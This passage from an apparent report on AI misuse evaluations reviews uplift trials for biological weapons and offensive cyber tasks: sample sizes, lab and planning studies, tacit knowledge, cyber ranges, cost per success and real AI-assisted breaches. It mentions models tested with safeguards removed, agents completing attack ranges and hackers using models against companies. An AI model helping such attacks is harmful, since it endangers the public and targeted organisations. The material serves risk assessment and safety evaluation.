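In either case, failing to find a significant difference is not evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which evaluators decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, ruling out an increase of five percentage points takes about 235 people per group, at a one-sided 5% level and 80% power. Few misuse studies have been that large. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Only five reported a sample size, and the largest of those had 100 participants divided among four groups.

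*Principles and Guidelines* makes 33 recommendations, including that researchers choose one main outcome in advance, run a pilot to check that the task is neither too hard nor too easy, and measure participants' skill with AI before randomly assigning them to groups. It also recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that the benefit of a better layout is not mistaken for help from the model. The recommendations draw on long experience with trials in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following this set improves studies of AI.

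Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal hypothesis tests make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would instead record in detail how participants work with the AI and where they go wrong. In early sessions, for instance, they saw a version of ChatGPT repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A success rate alone would not reveal this kind of failure, which a developer might fix in the next version.

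Their evidence, the ten-person pilot and these early sessions, is enough to show that observation helps but not that statistics are useless. A company still needs statistics to decide whether AI adds two percentage points or 20.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group: one divided by the chance that the attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the rule gives 100 participants, because the attacker might keep trying until something with a 1% chance of success worked. But a trial with 100 people would have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. Testing 100 people once each also misses what a single attacker would learn from each failure over 100 attempts.

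### What volunteers cannot show

Even a large trial observes only people who agreed to take part, and only on the route to a weapon that the researchers chose. One evaluator whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on another.

Trials are also short compared with the time a determined attacker might spend. Participants in the biology trial had 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, while an attacker might continue for a year. It is hard to predict whether the extra months would shrink the uplift by letting people without AI catch up, as in the invented trial, or increase it by letting people with AI turn their lead in the early steps into finished work.

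Volunteers usually can't hire anyone, so they are a reasonable model of an isolated attacker, but not of a group that can pay an expert when it gets stuck. Such a group might gain little skill from AI and still save the expert's wages.

Volunteers also have no reason to fear arrest, because they have permission to do the work, and they lose only time if they fail. Bonuses can make them try harder but don't make them wonder whether the AI company is reading their messages. A trial therefore can't show whether AI makes people more or less willing to attempt an attack. Its success rates apply only to people who have already decided to try, and an assessor has to estimate how many such people there are from other evidence.

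## How biosecurity assessments count cost

Biosecurity assessments mostly measure whether AI gives novices skills they lack, because assessors worry most about a large increase in the number of people who could make a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people can already make a dangerous virus, 30 million others have some scientific education, and one person in a million would want to use such a virus. An AI that gave the larger group the skill would raise the expected number of people both able and willing about a thousandfold, from 0.03 to about 30, while one that only made the trained people twice as fast would not change that number.

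Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for worrying about biology in particular. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and widely sold equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. If that is right, know-how is one of the main obstacles left. But someone with a few years of training needs much less help than a novice, so AI could make partly trained people dangerous well before it makes beginners dangerous.

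### Trials of written plans

In the first trials, people wrote plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people with varied expertise plan an attack in small teams, with up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models. Judges found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without AI. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher. The models refused some requests, so the results may understate what they could do.

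In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also from 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI also timed the answers and found no clear pattern.

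Anthropic's planning trials of 2025 had a much more worrying result. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports eight to ten people in each group and lists no such trial for the six other AI companies it reviewed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors.

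This was part of the reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. But a better plan can still fail. Anthropic had written that in an earlier trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

### Trials in the laboratory and on computers

Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures with or without Claude. It found no evidence that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. This evidence was weak because the pilot was small and the tasks were easy, and Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study.

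Hong and colleagues ran the larger study, a laboratory trial, at the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the goal.

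Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core virus-making sequence. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, so the forecasters had overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

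Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets this as some assurance that the effect was not large, with signs that AI helped modestly. In a 2026 post for METR, one of the trial's authors writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

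In the same month, Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a study that seemed to show the opposite. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours, with either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

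Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. On questions about human pathogens, for example, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus that is difficult to work with. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve participants had Mythos Preview, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

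The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet group, but they still contained 4.3 fatal errors on average, and the best contained two. The average was 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse than its predecessor, so chance or differences between the trials probably explain some of these gaps. Participants in the earlier trial, for instance, could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

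Many newer assessments test the model without a human user. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes tests of whether OpenAI's model can predict the outcome of unpublished experiments, invent methods for computational biology and carry out laboratory work in a simulation. Such tests can keep up with new releases, whereas the Active Site trial took a four-person team more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models.

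### Why the results differ

A written plan gets credit for each correct part, but a laboratory procedure works only if every necessary part is correct. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and AI raises the share of steps a novice gets right from 40% to 60%. The written score rises by 20 points. If errors are independent and nobody can correct them, the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from about 0.01% to 0.6%, a change too small for any affordable laboratory trial to detect. A rise from 80% to 95% adds only 15 points to the written score but increases the chance of complete success from 11% to 60%. A higher written score may therefore make almost no difference in the laboratory or a large one, depending on the starting score.

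Experts had also done part of the novice's work by writing the computer problems in the right technical terms, so a novice could pass them straight to the AI. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why AI models that outperform experts on tests helped novices so little. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

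The control group's resources also made a difference. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that with the paper provided, participants only had to read it rather than search for the right source. Model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the result, but if this explanation is right, much of AI's benefit to novices elsewhere came from helping them find the right information.

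*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The headline results fit that conclusion, but the only monitored step at which the AI group fell behind in the laboratory trial was completing the DNA assembly task, which was partly digital. The task began with a problem that participants could solve entirely on a computer.

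### Wrong advice in the 2025 trial

For that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and then join them by hand. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 made the correct products. It therefore looked as though 44 people had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

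*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that contradicts this interpretation. Many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The researchers read the lab notebooks to find out which pieces each person used in the final attempt.

| People in the AI group who | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
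|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Made the correct products | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate of those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Of the 44 apparent failures of hands-on skill, 27 involved the wrong DNA or the wrong method. In total, 31 people went wrong before or while choosing their approach, and 17 had a workable approach and failed at the bench. In the conversations, the AI models often gave wrong advice.

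Better advice might have doubled the number of successes. If the 31 people who did not use the right approach had used it and succeeded as often as the other 29, about 25 of the 60 would have made the correct products. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If the 31 had succeeded only half as often as the 29, the total would have been about 18.

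These counts cover only the group with AI, and the internet group had to make the same choices, so neither figure is an estimate of uplift. The reanalysis weakens the view that hands-on skill was the only barrier. On this task, bad advice and poor choices stopped more people than lack of hands-on skill did. But 59% of those with a workable approach still failed, so hands-on skill was also a barrier.

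Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Coping with bad questions may matter just as much as avoiding mistakes, since novices often don't know how to ask. Both changes improve the advice, but it would take another laboratory trial to show how many more people would succeed. Until then, the 2025 result is weak evidence about current models.

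Progress in biology has been uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November model as highly capable but finds mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a biological weapon requires a lot of it, an AI that only gives advice will help a novice much less than you would expect from its test scores.

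In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure or recognise common faults takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years to learn, and diagnosing a fault that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

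American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in an international competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but most of those people had teachers and colleagues and could talk openly about their work.

The laboratory trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and visual judgment, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at it within eight weeks. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. However, very few participants completed the core sequence, even though the organisers had simplified parts of it.

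The history of weapons programmes provides the best case for the barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that even large investments rarely achieved the expected results. Living organisms respond unpredictably to small changes in handling, so a programme depends on experienced people who can work together and pass on what they know. Secrecy hinders this by separating them from one another and from outside colleagues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

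This history suggests that a correct protocol may not be enough. Anthropic similarly notes of its own trial that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. The laboratory trial also left out much of what made the historical programmes hard. Its participants completed separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project, set up a laboratory or work in secret.

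Those programmes, however, had no AI. A model can give a secretive group some of the advice it would otherwise need from outside colleagues, and can put into words some knowledge that experts have never bothered to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Its evidence concerns the quality of the guidance. The Active Site trial shows how far novices can still be from success even with AI models to guide them, although errors in the 2025 models' advice make it an imperfect test of the paper's claim.

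Much of the dispute depends on whether the easiest dangerous route needs only basic skills. Jia and colleagues may be right that it does, but nobody could prove this publicly without describing the route. The dispute also depends on whether models can take over the harder judgments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. It uses such tasks because everyday laboratory work includes problems like failed experiments and ambiguous images, which Jia and colleagues place between manual skill and expert judgment. OpenAI reports progress between two of its recent models, as well as remaining weaknesses.

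It therefore seems unwise to rely on tacit knowledge as a lasting defence against novices, because the basic skills can be learned and AI advice on the rest is improving. It would also be wrong to treat the barrier as a myth for every kind of weapon. Jia and colleagues' title might suggest this, but their argument is more careful.

### Counting other costs

Most of the published conclusions concern skill. The table shows what the same studies say about other costs and about trained biologists.

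| What the assessor counts | Best published evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Novices completing the virus-making sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No uplift found with 2025 models |
| Days until success | About six days sooner with AI in cell culture | Some uplift on one task |
| Hours of work per completed sequence | About 2,850 with AI, 2,250 without | No saving found |
| Money | None | Cannot be tested |
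| Access to materials | Written plans only | Cannot be tested in practice |
| Trained biologists' written protocols | Significantly better with AI | Uplift on paper |
| Trained biologists' laboratory work | No controlled trial | Cannot be tested |

The AI group finished cell culture sooner than the internet group and needed fewer attempts. In the DNA assembly task, it also submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the internet group's, so submitting them earlier was of little benefit.

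The hours in the table are based on attendance, which averaged 37 four-hour sessions, or 148 hours, per participant. If both groups attended equally, the 77 people with AI completed four sequences in about 11,400 hours of work, and the 76 without it completed five in about 11,250. The difference amounts to roughly one person's success, so it is not evidence that AI wastes time. But the six days saved on one task did not produce a visible saving on the whole sequence.

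For trained people, the evidence on time savings is mostly opinion. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to probe Mythos Preview for help with biological and chemical weapons and to rate it from zero to four. The median rating was two, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several experts said it could compress weeks of reading across disciplines into one session. Such impressions can be unreliable. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI thought it less helpful in the eighth week than they had in the second, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

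Faster reading may also shorten a project less than it seems to. If a project takes 12 months, with two spent on reading and planning and ten on laboratory work, an AI that eliminated the reading and planning would save only 17% of the time. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If this holds for weapons work too, AI would speed up choosing a plan much more than carrying it out.

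None of these trials measured how much money AI would save an attacker. The Active Site trial supplied the equipment and materials and paid people to attend. METR puts the trial's total cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but much of that went on things an attacker wouldn't pay for, such as running a trial with two groups. The AI group made fewer attempts at cell culture, so it probably used less material. Publishing what each participant used and what it cost would let researchers estimate that saving, and would be one of the cheaper additions to a future trial. That estimate would still leave out what an attacker saves by not hiring an expert, which is probably much more.

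The planning trials scored descriptions of how to acquire the materials for a weapon, but nobody had to acquire them. The laboratory trial took access to materials for granted. Anthropic also tests whether its models can design orders that get past DNA companies' screening, and Mythos Preview did worse at this than two earlier Claude models. This test covers one obstacle and is done on a computer, so it does not show whether a person could obtain everything else a weapon needs.

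Outside a trial, few beginners have free use of a well-equipped laboratory. People with such access are mostly students, technicians and scientists, who already have some of the skill. An assessor who accounted for access would therefore focus less on complete beginners and more on people with partial training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but all their participants were close to beginners in the relevant techniques.

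The choice of whether to count help to trained scientists would change the conclusion most. The best evidence shows little or no uplift from 2025 models for novices working in a laboratory, but significant uplift from a 2026 model for trained biologists writing protocols. Because the models and tasks also differed, these results don't prove that scientific training makes AI more useful. OpenAI's 2024 trial compared experts and students directly. Experts gained more, but the differences could have been due to chance. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't settle the question because none of its experts used AI.

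AI could plausibly help experts more than beginners, because experts ask better questions and notice more errors. Yet several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, although one warned that people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They might gain more than beginners or specialists, since they know enough to check an answer and still have something to learn from it.

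A model that makes fewer fatal errors in the protocols could help a specialist without helping a novice. A novice who can't find the errors is no closer to a working virus with four of them than with seven. A specialist who needed a day to find and correct each error would save three days.

Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of the threshold it then used for advanced weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" by making trained people more productive. It decided that the threshold was meant to capture a different danger, and said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up existing experts. Someone who counted experts' time as a cost would have had to treat that uncertainty as central.

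Assessors have since begun to pay more attention to experts. The group MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run more trials with people and to let outsiders do their own assessments.

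A laboratory trial with experts would be hard to run. According to METR, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Researchers could start with harmless procedures that are new to trained biologists, and record hours, materials and errors as well as success. That would at least show whether experts save time in the laboratory as they do on paper.

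## How cyberattack assessments count cost

Cyberattack assessments can measure money, time and scale more directly than biosecurity assessments can, because the attacks run on computers. An evaluator can build a simulated company network, let an AI model attack it, then reset the network and let the model try again, without harming anyone. Ten attempts may cost less than a thousand dollars in model fees, whereas the laboratory trial of novices making a virus cost $1.9 million. Evaluators can also usually tell easily whether an attack worked.

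Much of the work has a market price too. Security experts earn wages, AI companies charge by the token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes), and many organisations pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. So an evaluator can compare the price of using AI with the price of the labour it replaces. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described cybersecurity as largely limited by labour, and so well suited to automation, years before AI models could do much of the work.

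### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators can watch a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates the network of a small company with about 20 machines. The model being tested starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

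By mid-2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed this range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten attempts in a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The American models got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3 but completed the attack six or seven times as often. The completion rate is more relevant to an attacker who gains nothing until the last step, and the average step reached is more relevant to one who can sell passwords stolen along the way.

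The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to success planted by its designers. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Evaluators can still track progress on this range by measuring whether the cost per success falls.

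### Tasks rated in expert hours

AISI also gives models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and rates each by how long an expert would take. From the results it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a chosen probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. The model itself may take much less time than the expert, since an AI may do three hours of expert work in a few minutes.

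In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so they are too easy to measure its limit. The human times are also uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

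The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a public competition in March 2025 in which the best AI agent finished in the top 10% of 8,129 registered human teams. More than half of those teams solved nothing, and among the rest the agent was in the top 21%. AI could then solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research tested ten professionals in 2026 and found that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about three hours. The length of task AI could complete probably grew more than threefold between the two tests, because a professional would need less than an hour for a challenge that takes the median competitor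 an hour.

The dollar cost of expert hours depends on the wage used to convert them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) prices an expert at $45 an hour, which it calls conservative, and finds AI models 62 to 450 times cheaper. The work was mapping possible attack routes from five security exercises, without carrying out any attacks. At $45 an hour, the 20 hours for The Last Ones would cost $900. At the average Russian wage in the phishing study, about $5 an hour, they would cost about $100, although a skilled hacker presumably earns more than the average.

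A full run on this range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices. If a model at that price completed the range in six of ten attempts, each success would cost an average of about $142. That is far less than hiring the $900 expert but more than hiring the $100 one. A criminal may have to pay more than the wage for lawful work, since the expert would want compensation for the risk of prison.

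### Tasks priced in dollars

Bug bounties put a price on individual software flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. AI agents had up to three attempts to find a flaw without being told what it was, to exploit one from a description, or to fix one. The table gives results for four of the eight agents, with cost per success calculated from model fees.

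| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Fees per flaw found | Flaws exploited, of 40 | Fees per flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 5 | $24.60 | 19 | $1.79 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $92.50 | 23 | $1.74 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $101.50 | 27 | $2.33 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | – | 22 | $0.23 |

These figures treat the fees in the paper as totals for all 40 tasks. The paper labels them as costs per task, but the custom agents' runs were too short to cost that much each.

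Finding a flaw cost at least ten times as much as exploiting one from a description. The agent with the most exploits was not the cheapest. A criminal with thousands of potential victims would do better with GPT-4.1, which cost about a tenth as much per success, while someone who had to get into one particular system might prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The five flaws that OpenAI's agent found had earned bounties of $3,720, about 30 times the fees. A bounty is what the owner pays to learn about a flaw. A criminal might make far more from the same flaw, or nothing, so this ratio doesn't measure the profit from an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures leave out the harm from exploits. They also report that the agents completed $69,508 worth of fixes, but that total combines the results of all eight agents, so it counts many bounties several times. No single agent completed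 more than $14,422 worth.

Those models date from early 2025. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's later test of newer models on a copy of its own research platform. For less than £150 in fees, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

The fees were probably the smaller part of the cost. When models only read the source code, they flagged many flaws as serious that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort them. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time. Hypothetically, 20 hours of sorting by an engineer earning £75 an hour would cost £1,500, more than the fees for the whole two-week project.

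### People with and without AI

In a RAND trial, novices and more technical people had eight hours to attempt hacking challenges, with or without AI chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with them.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands. Using two Claude models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

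The second test had no control group and no novices, so it did not measure uplift directly. A controlled trial seems very unlikely to reverse the conclusion, though, because people almost never solved the harder challenges and an agent now solves them for a few dollars. Part of the change comes from how people use the model. Someone with a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and describe what happened, while an agent does all of this itself. The novice still has to install the agent, but Sperisen and colleagues expect this to become easier, partly because chatbots can explain how.

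Agents do not always do so well alone, as the trial by Yu and colleagues showed.

### Success against spending

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how much computing the AI could use. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. This raised its performance on 36 challenges from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40%, without outside information or help from a stronger model. The increase is relative to the agent's starting performance, so a rise from 30% to 42% of challenges would be a 40% improvement. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei puts the price of the computing at under $36.

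The researchers tried five ways of using the computing time. They let the agent retry, gave it more steps per attempt, had it rewrite its instructions after a failure, trained it on its own successes, and let it redesign its way of working. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential.

Retries alone can make a large difference. Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at a challenge and *c* of them succeed. The probability that *k* attempts drawn from these include at least one success is

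1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeds in three of 12 attempts scores 25% if the evaluator allows one attempt and 84% if the evaluator allows five.

Whether an attacker gets five attempts depends on the target. Someone trying to crack a stolen password file on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. The 25% is more relevant when attempts are limited, although an attacker can first practise on a copy of the target.

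Recent models make better use of large token budgets than older ones did. AISI and the security company Irregular tested this in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Even at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so evaluators who set a tight cap can miss a dangerous ability while saving only a few dollars.

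Token budgets also affect time horizons. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that rerunning the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, raised its horizon from 3.1 expert hours to 10.5. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain that size would take about ten months. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the token budget, since only failed tasks were rerun.

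A curve of success against spending is much more informative than a single score. The table gives points on an invented curve, assuming that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | – |
| $2 | 2% | $100 |
| $5 | 10% | $50 |
| $10 | 25% | $40 |
| $20 | 40% | $50 |
| $40 | 50% | $80 |
| $80 | 55% | $145 |

An evaluator who stopped at $1 would report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who can retry would abandon each attempt at $10 and start again, paying $40 per success on average. An attacker with only one attempt would rather spend $80 than $10, because that more than doubles the probability of success. Near the bottom of the table, doubling the budget adds only five percentage points, so the remaining attempts probably fail for reasons other than a lack of money.

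AISI and Irregular found this dip in the cost per success on their own difficult tasks. The cost is higher with a very small budget because the model hardly ever finishes, and with a very large one because much of the money goes on attempts in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. Successful attempts end before spending the full budget, so the real cost per success would be somewhat lower than in the table.

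### One result against three baselines

One example is a task that would take an expert three hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completes half the time. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on a set of tasks it always solved, and that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well overall for about $6. The table combines these figures with the $45 wage. The figures come from different tests, so they are only rough.

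| The attacker's alternative | Chance of success | Cost per success | What Opus 4.6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try unaided, as a novice | Near zero | Very high, if success is possible | The attacker can do something new |
| Hire a professional with existing tools | Near 100% | $135 | The work costs $30 instead, but is less reliable |
| Use GLM-5.2 | About 50% | $12 | Very little, and the fees are higher |

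Each of the three conclusions is correct for the attacker it describes. The first matters most if many people want to attack but lack the skill. The second matters most when the attackers are criminal groups that already employ hackers and could now use fewer of them or carry out more attacks. The third matters when deciding whether to withdraw Opus 4.6, because attackers could still use GLM-5.2.

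The open-weight comparison would have had a different result in February, before GLM-5.2 existed. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap can be large for the newest models. In July, the most capable American models turned known software flaws into full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A developer releasing one of those American models without safeguards could not claim that attackers already had an equivalent.

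An open-weight model can also greatly reduce costs without adding new abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. An assessor who looked only for new abilities would find no marginal risk in V4-Pro, although it cut the fees by 98%.

Even Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts on The Last Ones could be valuable. If a run cost $46, as it does with GLM-5.2, a success would cost about $460, roughly half the expert's $900. This assumes the attacker can fail nine times without anyone noticing, which is much easier on a range without defenders than in a real company.

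### AI in real attacks

Real attacks show which of these savings criminals actually use. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), documented misuse until 2025 was mostly assistive: attackers used AI to write better phishing emails, develop malware faster, translate text and research targets. The 2024 phishing experiment dates from that period.

Since then, AI has taken over more of the attack. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes that many of them used hacking programs built to test companies' defences, run with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used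 to breach the European Commission in October.

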